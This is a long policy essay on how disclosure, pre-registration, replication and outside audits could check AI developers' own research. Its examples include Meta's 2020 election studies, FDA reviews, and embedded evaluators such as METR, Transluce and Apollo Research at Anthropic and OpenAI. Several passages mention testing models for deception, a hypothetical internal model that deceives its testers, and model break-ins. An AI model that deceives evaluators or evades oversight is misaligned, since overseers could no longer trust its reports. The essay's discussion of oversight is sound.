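A register of projects would show outsiders which studies a developer never published. For published studies, medicine and economics rely on three older safeguards: authors declare their conflicts of interest, they file their plans before seeing the data, and other researchers repeat the work. Meta's studies of the 2020 US election applied all three to a company's own data, so they give some idea of how the safeguards would work for AI developers.

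### What authors have to declare

Medical journals commonly ask authors to complete a standard disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which covers gifts of equipment, materials and services as well as money. In the United States, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act requires drug and device companies to report what they pay to doctors, so readers can check an author's declaration against a public database. A similar database of AI developers' payments to researchers would allow the same check.

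The American Economic Association, which publishes several leading journals, requires authors to name any interested party that gave them at least $10,000 in total over the past three years. Access to data counts as in-kind support. Authors must also disclose whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before it circulated. An economist in OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange who submitted a paper to one of these journals would have to declare the grant, the usage data and the company's review.

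Free use of an AI model is also support in kind, but credits an author received for an earlier project could easily be worth less than $10,000. Early access to an unreleased model has no market price, although it may help a researcher's career more than a grant would. Journals could remove doubt about what to disclose by asking specifically about data, credits and early access, whatever their value.

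The National Bureau of Economic Research circulates economists' papers before journals have accepted them, and publishes authors' disclosures alongside. For one paper about AI, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb name the OpenAI and Anthropic models that helped with their research, but don't say whether they paid for them. Goldfarb reports "no direct conflicts of interest", then lists more than 30 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, that have provided grants, consulting work or invitations to speak. Such a full list is better than "none", but readers have to work out which ties matter.

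Declarations also fail when authors leave things out, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in social media research, or when readers never reach them. A busy legislative aide may read only the abstract, and *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) cites research showing that fewer than 20% of the abstracts of drug trials in prominent journals named the funder.

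### How people react to a declaration

*A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, tested how doctors respond to funding disclosures. The researchers asked 269 specialists in internal medicine to read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no one as the funder.

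The doctors recognised good methods and trusted the better trials more. But they were less willing to believe a trial or prescribe the drug if a company had funded the trial, even when it was large and well designed. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012), this worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who argued that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding. A cardiologist defended the doctors in a reply, NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Some discount is reasonable when the company may have run other trials, but it should still take the trial's quality into account.

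The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying disclosure, so they may have shown the suspicion they thought was expected. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues avoided this problem by using 75 real abstracts of company-funded trials and not telling the 354 French general practitioners who read them what the study was about. The practitioners rated their confidence in the conclusions from 0 to 10. Naming the funder changed the average rating by 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0). Naming both the funder and the authors' conflicts of interest changed it by −0.4 points (−1.3 to 0.4). The study could detect only a large effect, so a modest drop in confidence remains possible.

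*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* also found that naming a company funder made no difference to how reliable Dutch psychiatrists thought a trial was, even though they were wary of the industry. Together, these experiments suggest that a funding statement may make readers too suspicious, or may have no effect on them.

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes a laboratory game in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The second group recommended higher values, and higher still when guessers knew about this incentive. Guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off. Advisers may have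 exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or because they felt that the warning freed them from the duty to be fair.

A developer's white paper that draws on a selection of other people's studies leaves more room for exaggeration than an experiment with published methods. Legislators should not trust such a paper more because it states who wrote it. The disclosure is most useful as a prompt to ask what else the company tested and whether it could have stopped publication.

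### Registering a plan in advance

Pre-registration limits what researchers can change after they see their results. Before collecting data, they publish a dated record of their question, main outcome and planned analysis. Suppose a state tests a useless AI tool on its caseworkers and measures ten unrelated outcomes, such as speed, errors and job satisfaction. If each has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. If the researchers registered speed as their main outcome but later present job satisfaction as the purpose of the study, readers can check the record and see the change.

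The best-known evidence on registration comes from large heart trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had appeared in the US government's public registry before publication.

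Researchers on 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that without a registered main outcome, researchers might have been able to report almost half of the trials as successes.

They also considered other explanations. Tougher comparisons are unlikely to explain the difference, since about 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo. A shortage of good new drugs is also unlikely, because researchers had already studied nearly all the treatments. Companies hadn't withdrawn either, since 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or free medicine. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for another treatment to help, and the institute had become more directly involved in running trials. Because all the later trials had registered and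 none of the earlier ones had, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

The trials' dates are another reason for caution, because 12 of the 25 later trials had begun before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Their researchers registered them before publication but can't have done so before the trials started. If those trials already had fixed plans, registration had less effect than the two percentages suggest.

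Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop from 57% to 8%, and the drop probably overstates what registration alone achieved. Turner and colleagues' later study of antidepressants supports the view that registration helps, because journals reported negative trials more accurately, though still imperfectly, once registration was common.

### When the developer has already seen the data

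Registration suits an experiment that has not begun, such as a trial of a new coding assistant. AI developers have no shared register of their studies, so readers have to look for a registration in each paper and check that it predates data collection.

Registering a study early does not rule out private trials beforehand. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that social media companies can test designs internally before they declare one publicly. Suppose an AI developer tests its assistant on five kinds of task and finds time savings of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 50%. It then registers a study of the task with the 50% saving and recruits new participants. The new sample guards against a chance result, but the developer has still picked the task on which its assistant does best. The published result would be close to 50%, although the average across the five tasks is 20%. Registries could ask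 developers to list any earlier trials of the same product.

Pre-registration is weakest for studies of usage records, because the developer's economists can look at those records every day. They could notice that automated requests were rising fastest in customer service and then register that finding as a prediction. The date on the plan would be genuine, but no outsider could tell that the economists already knew the answer.

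A developer could avoid this by registering a plan for conversations that have not happened yet. A plan registered in March for conversations from April to June would be a real prediction. Alternatively, an outside custodian could withhold a random half of the existing records while the economists explored the rest. Testing their findings on the withheld half would expose patterns that arose by luck in the first, but not those caused by a passing event that affected both, such as the rush of tax questions before the US deadline.

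Outside researchers could also write all their analysis code before the company extracts any data. The company would run the code once, and the researchers would publish whatever it produced. Anthropic's pilot with outside groups came close to this by accident, but the groups could not fix badly worded questions. Researchers could catch some of those mistakes, without seeing the results, by practising on an invented dataset with the same structure.

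Some journals go further and accept a paper before its results exist. Reviewers judge the question and the method, and the journal promises to publish whatever the researchers find. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of such papers in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this route for ideas they already doubt, so the format may not explain the whole gap. It would still be a useful commitment for an AI developer, because the journal would already be expecting the paper when any unwelcome results arrived.

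### Private logs and retired models

Replication can mean re-running an analysis on the original data or repeating a study with new participants. An outsider re-analysed METR's published data on programmers, but outsiders can't do the same with an AI developer's conversation logs, which contain customers' private messages.

The American Economic Association's journals normally require authors to deposit their data and code, but authors with restricted data can instead explain how others might apply for access to it. For a developer's logs, that may only mean asking the developer. The code is still useful without the data, because readers can find mistakes in it and see which choices the authors made.

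A study is harder to repeat once the developer withdraws the model it used. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would stop offering Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about 100 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe the problem in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. After researchers complained, OpenAI restored their access. Researchers can keep their own copies of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, but most studies of AI in the workplace involve commercial products.

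Even a model that is still on sale may not be the same from one study to the next. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) of Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, ran one open-weight model through two hosting companies and got scores of 26 and 62 on the same set of office tasks. They report that the first host rejected requests with more than four images and the second cut off very long answers. The researchers argue that an outsider can't control all such settings for closed models. Their own results are also hard to repeat because they keep the tasks secret, ran each system only once, and could not name a third host, whose terms prohibit benchmarking.

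AI also changes so quickly that a faithful replication may arrive too late to be useful. Another team could repeat METR's first trial with the original tools and confirm the slowdown, but a state choosing software in late 2026 would learn little from the result.

Researchers can instead repeat the method on newer models, as METR did when it invited the same programmers back. The comparison is most informative if the new study also includes the old model. Suppose a developer reported in 2025 that its assistant cut the time for a task by 40%, and an independent team finds the same saving with the 2026 version, so the assistant appears not to have improved. If the team also tests the 2025 version and measures a saving of only 25%, then the saving has grown by 15 percentage points, and the developer's original figure was too high for the people in the new study. Developers could make such comparisons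 possible by keeping old versions available to researchers for a few years.

A method can go out of date too, as METR found when many programmers became unwilling to work without AI.

### Meta's studies of the 2020 election

In August 2020 Facebook, now Meta, announced that 17 academics would join its own researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Facebook (2020) expected between 200,000 and 400,000 adults to take part. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose the other 15. None of them took money from the company, which Tucker told Fortune (2020) was "crucial to our independence".

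Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to watch and report on the project. He observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews, according to *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

| What Facebook promised | What happened |
|---|---|
| The academics would be independent and unpaid | They took no money, but Meta paid for the research |
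| Facebook would have no veto over findings | The lead authors, all academics, had the final say over each paper, but Meta could refuse requests on legal or privacy grounds |
| The team would register its plans in advance | It did, but each plan was to become public only with its results |
| Other researchers could check the work | They can apply to use data without names in a controlled archive, but the academics never held the raw data on individuals |

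Because the plans stayed private until publication, readers could compare a finished paper with its plan but could not see the plan for a paper that never appeared. Wagner's account partly fills this gap by reporting that the team intended to write 17 papers. Six had appeared in journals by May 2025, according to the updated version of Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

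Wagner judged the research "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking", but did not consider the project a model for others. The academics won arguments about methods and controlled how they interpreted the results. But Meta would not let them invent new features to test, so they could only switch off or adjust what Facebook already had. Meta's staff ran the code that analysed individual data while the academics watched on a shared screen.

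The outside researchers also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. One paper's lead authors asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data, since another team on the project had some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or reluctance to volunteer information. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to offer anything more.

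Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the papers least likely to show large effects. Experiments were also quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal, so the academics had good reasons to agree. As a result, the first headlines, in July 2023, were mostly favourable to Facebook.

In one of those experiments, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the share of posts people saw that came from politically like-minded sources. The share fell from 54% to 36% for three months. Among about 23,000 participants, the researchers found no measurable change in eight political attitudes. This is strong evidence about a three-month change during a heated campaign, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't show what years of using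 Facebook had already done.

Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, went further, citing the studies as part of growing evidence that Facebook's main features do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner told Hendrix that no serious researcher had claimed they did, and *Science* also objected to Clegg's interpretation. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers but held it back when Stroud and Tucker protested. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout", which is more independence than Wagner's account supports.

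Critics have also exaggerated. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), reject a charge that the project let Meta control how researchers coded their variables, though they agree that companies have too much power over access to data. The project also produced results that did not suit Meta. In a working paper of April 2025, people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election reported slightly better emotional health, according to the *US 2020 Election Study* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile.

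### The feed that changed during the experiment

The main dispute concerns an experiment that Facebook hosted from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some users a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept Facebook's usual algorithm. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 41% lower with the algorithm, so it seemed to protect users from misinformation.

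But Meta had made 63 temporary emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, even though the changes altered the comparison group's feed. In a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between 3 November and early March. They argued that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent benefit.

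A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. If 10% of the content in the newest-first feed came from untrustworthy sources, the algorithmic feed would have averaged 5.9%, or 41% less. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% for about the last 50 of the experiment's 90 days, that share would have averaged about 6.8% without them, or 32% less than the newest-first feed. This estimate assumes that the emergency changes caused the whole fall, but Bagchi and colleagues note that the amount of misinformation in circulation may also have changed. It also assumes that both teams measured the same thing, although they defined untrustworthy sources differently.

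Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their overall conclusions stood. They had also warned in the original paper that a different algorithm might have given different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not justify citing the experiment as evidence about Facebook's feed in ordinary times. *Science* published an editorial alongside the criticism, and its editor, Holden Thorp, said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that readers of the paper needed to know about the concerns.

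It is less clear who should have raised the problem earlier. Meta told Thorp that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced them publicly but the project's researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta had an obvious reason to limit false claims about the election, and Bagchi and colleagues present no evidence that it did so to improve the study's results. They are concerned that a company could change its platform for that purpose if it knew researchers were watching.

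The researchers had pre-registered their plan, but this did not prevent the problem because Meta had no duty to register changes to its product. The same thing could easily happen in a trial of an AI tool. If a state tests a chatbot with its caseworkers for three months and the developer replaces the model in week five, the average result will not measure the effect of either version. The state could require the developer to keep one version fixed for the trial, or at least to supply a dated list of changes so that analysts can examine the periods separately.

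Bagchi and colleagues could check the experiment only because Meta had shared a second dataset with outside researchers. Meta did not fund or review their study, but they needed the company's agreement to use the data. When they published their criticism in September 2024, Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to run the same check on the 2024 presidential election.

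## Outside audits, regulators' powers and access to data

The researchers who checked Facebook's experiment had to rely on the company's goodwill. Regulators of drugs, pesticides and food depend on studies that companies run on their own products, but the law lets them demand the underlying records, inspect the laboratories or find out which studies a company began. Few officials have such powers over AI developers, and the powers they do have concern safety rather than jobs.

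### Re-running a company's drug trial

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to give the FDA data on each patient in its trials as well as its own analysis. FDA statisticians rerun the main calculations and run alternative analyses. Inspectors visit some of the trial clinics and compare the submitted data with patients' files.

These checks can expose a flattering analysis. Suppose 100 people take a drug and 100 take a placebo, and half of the placebo group improve. In the drug group, 20 people drop out because of side effects and 48 of the other 80 improve. If the company leaves out the dropouts, it can report a success rate of 60%. A reviewer with the patient data can count them as failures, which lowers the rate to 48%, slightly below the placebo group's 50%.

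A drug company pays the FDA a fee of more than $4 million for a typical application, and a standard review takes ten months to a year. Industry fees cover much of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews, so the agency depends partly on the companies it checks for its funding.

The FDA's access to trial data did little for doctors who could not see its files, as Turner's antidepressant study showed. Officials can also disregard their own reviewers. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, because it reduced a protein linked to the disease. The agency's statistical reviewer had found no convincing evidence that the drug helped patients, and none of the 11 outside advisers had judged the evidence sufficient. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen before the decision.

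### Inspecting laboratories and listing studies

Re-analysis can't detect fraud that began before anyone entered the data. In 1976 an FDA scientist, Adrian Gross, noticed suspicious records from Industrial Bio-Test, an Illinois laboratory that ran a large share of America's toxicity tests on drugs and chemicals. Investigators found that staff had invented results and replaced animals that died during studies with new ones. A jury convicted three former executives in 1983.

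The FDA responded with rules on Good Laboratory Practice, which took effect in 1979. A laboratory has to write a plan before each study, keep its raw records and tissue samples, and have staff who did not work on the study check it. Government inspectors can visit. The rules require extra staff and a lot of paperwork, and many university laboratories can't afford to comply.

Inspectors can establish that a laboratory followed its study plan, but the plan itself may be bad. In 2008 the FDA's draft assessment of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, relied mainly on two industry-funded studies that met the laboratory rules. Academic scientists objected that the agency had given too little weight to university studies with more sensitive methods. Some laboratories also continued to cheat. In 1994 a court sent the owner of Craven Laboratories, in Texas, to prison for falsifying tests of pesticide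 residues.

AI developers could adopt the record-keeping part of these rules fairly cheaply, since computers already log most tests. Anthropic's first review of break-ins by its models missed one because staff had not found the relevant records. A complete archive would have made that mistake less likely.

The European Union has tackled the problem of studies that regulators never see. In 2023 Axel Mie and Christina Rudén reported that pesticide companies had given American regulators 35 studies of effects on the developing brain but had not disclosed nine of them to the EU. Since March 2021, Regulation 2019/1381 has required companies to notify the European Food Safety Authority when they commission a study to support an application. The laboratory has to notify it too, so officials can compare the two lists. If a company submits an unregistered study, or leaves out a registered one without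 a good reason, the assessment stops until six months after the company corrects the fault.

The wider reform also requires the authority to publish the studies it receives, and it came with roughly €60 million a year in extra funding. The register leaves out studies that companies commissioned before March 2021. Companies also don't have to register early tests that they don't intend to use in an application.

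A similar list would have settled the state's contract decision in the earlier example, which depended on whether the developer had run one study or three. But the EU's penalty works because a pesticide company can't sell its product without approval, so a delay costs it money. An AI developer doesn't need approval to publish a white paper on productivity. A state could create a comparable penalty by refusing to consider unregistered studies when it buys AI tools.

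### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI safety has no equivalent of the FDA's review, so developers have made their own arrangements with outside testers. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. Such tests can miss problems that arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model's final version could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened much earlier in development.

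In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, as it explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Selected models and records; Transluce has six weeks and Apollo Research four months |
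| Payment | None, but Anthropic has supplied free use of its models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Choice of question | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Right to publish | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Assessors write their own reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
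| Power to stop a release | None | None |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

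Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail how its staff will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. They can read the models' unedited written reasoning and ask for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the staff who take part. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

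Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it tests four released models and one internal model, and only the internal model deceives the testers. The public report could give results only for the four that didn't. The board's safety committee would receive the full findings, but legislators would not.

Apollo Research has accepted a different restriction. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but lets the company withhold confirmation of a damaging account. Apollo Research can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding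 that is merely unfavourable.

METR has more freedom at OpenAI to choose what to look for, but only within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and legislators should probably treat it that way too.

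Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners work for an agency that can demand records and order a bank to change course, while METR can only publish. Even regulators with such powers may fail to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

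### What METR learned and what Anthropic removed

METR published a test of this kind of access in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, conducting about 15 interviews and examining internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

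The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the test scores. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's October announcement limits redactions to narrow categories, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of its models' design, but METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave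 out. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

Legislators can't see the missing evidence either. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report because it could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

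The reason is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot from Anthropic's training data and methods. Redactions mattered much less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions about the companies' AI agents. The subject may explain the difference, because evidence about the pace of research is especially valuable to competitors.

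Even so, METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that outsiders could not have found. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but a legislator could easily have taken it to mean well below two.

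METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Reviews can lead to corrections too. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February risk report after an earlier review.

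### Whom the evaluators depend on

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial part of that standard. It takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. But METR does depend on developers operationally, because it needs their permission to study their unreleased models and internal records.

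*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, is too close to Anthropic's staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. Job moves between developers and evaluators add to the concern. METR's founder and the economist Tom Cunningham both came from OpenAI, and an evaluator who hopes to join a developer has reason to avoid offending it. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

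Gyges wrote in September, before METR disputed Anthropic's account of its threshold and told the public how much evidence the company had removed. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would probably have done neither. Readers still can't tell whether METR softened any of its other conclusions.

Other evaluators have more obvious commercial interests. Apollo Research advertises a monitoring product called Watcher on the page that announces its OpenAI pilot. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, although the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help clients adopt Claude.

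Financial auditors have had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditing firms.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested changes to pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted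 less. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

METR's refusal of payment removes only one source of pressure, since Anthropic still chose METR and controls its access. A government could go further by charging large developers a levy, choosing the evaluators itself and paying a second team to repeat part of the first team's work. The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified people. METR already works with most of the leading American developers, so a second team might have to come from a government institute.

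### What the law requires of AI developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this.

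SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A statement is lawful if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

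Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how hard the ban might be to enforce. The statement was incomplete but accurate, since the company's central estimate was below two, and it concerned the speed of research rather than the risk of a disaster. The attorney general would also have had little reason to investigate without METR's access to the private version. The ban is more likely to deter outright falsehoods than selective wording, and it doesn't apply to claims about jobs or productivity.

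New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Legislators have amended it to resemble California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

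The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring an audit. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators for their most advanced models. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

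The code is voluntary, but it helps developers follow the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are closer to the FDA's than to any in the two American laws. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so officials may find a fault only after people have started using the model.

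### Amodei's plan and its critics

Dario Amodei proposed stricter American rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

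David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He has a point about costs. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $200 million. A revenue threshold like California's would protect the smallest companies, but not those just above it.

The plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, an odd request if the company only wanted to hold back competitors. Legislators can judge each measure separately. The cases of Aduhelm and Silicon Valley Bank suggest that a power to intervene does little if officials are reluctant to use it, so a law should specify which findings require a response.

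A law that requires developers to admit evaluators should also establish who can read what a developer redacts. In a letter, White refused to give Byrne's committee the full METR report and cited Amodei's plan as evidence that Anthropic takes the issue seriously. If the law left redactions to the company, a legislature could face the same refusal. The law could let a regulator or a few security-cleared committee staff see the full version in private.

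### Who checks claims about jobs

No regulator routinely examines developers' research on jobs and productivity. American consumer law offers some protection when a claim appears in an advertisement. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had put the figure at 53%. Officials could similarly question an advertisement that promises to save workers 95 minutes a day. A white paper on the future of employment is much harder to challenge, because it usually makes no specific promise to a buyer.

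Developers' economists sometimes ask outsiders to comment on their drafts. A critical flyingpenguin blog post, *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, notes that the acknowledgements in Anthropic's March 2026 paper on observed exposure list four outside labour economists, whereas those in an April study with the same lead author list only Anthropic staff. This doesn't show that the later study is worse. Even extensive outside comments can't replace an audit, because commenters normally see the draft but not the conversation logs behind it.

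Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers have to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator decides whether to approve each request. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator makes the final decision.

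This would have helped the academics who studied the 2020 election, since Meta could refuse their requests on its own authority. It would help less with research on AI and jobs. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold, but most business use of AI has nothing to do with search. The procedure also covers only research on certain risks to society, such as illegal content and threats to elections or public health, and the law doesn't name job losses among them.

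Platforms have resisted even simpler duties under the same article. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine came more than two years after those duties first applied to X, and AI products can change a great deal in that time.

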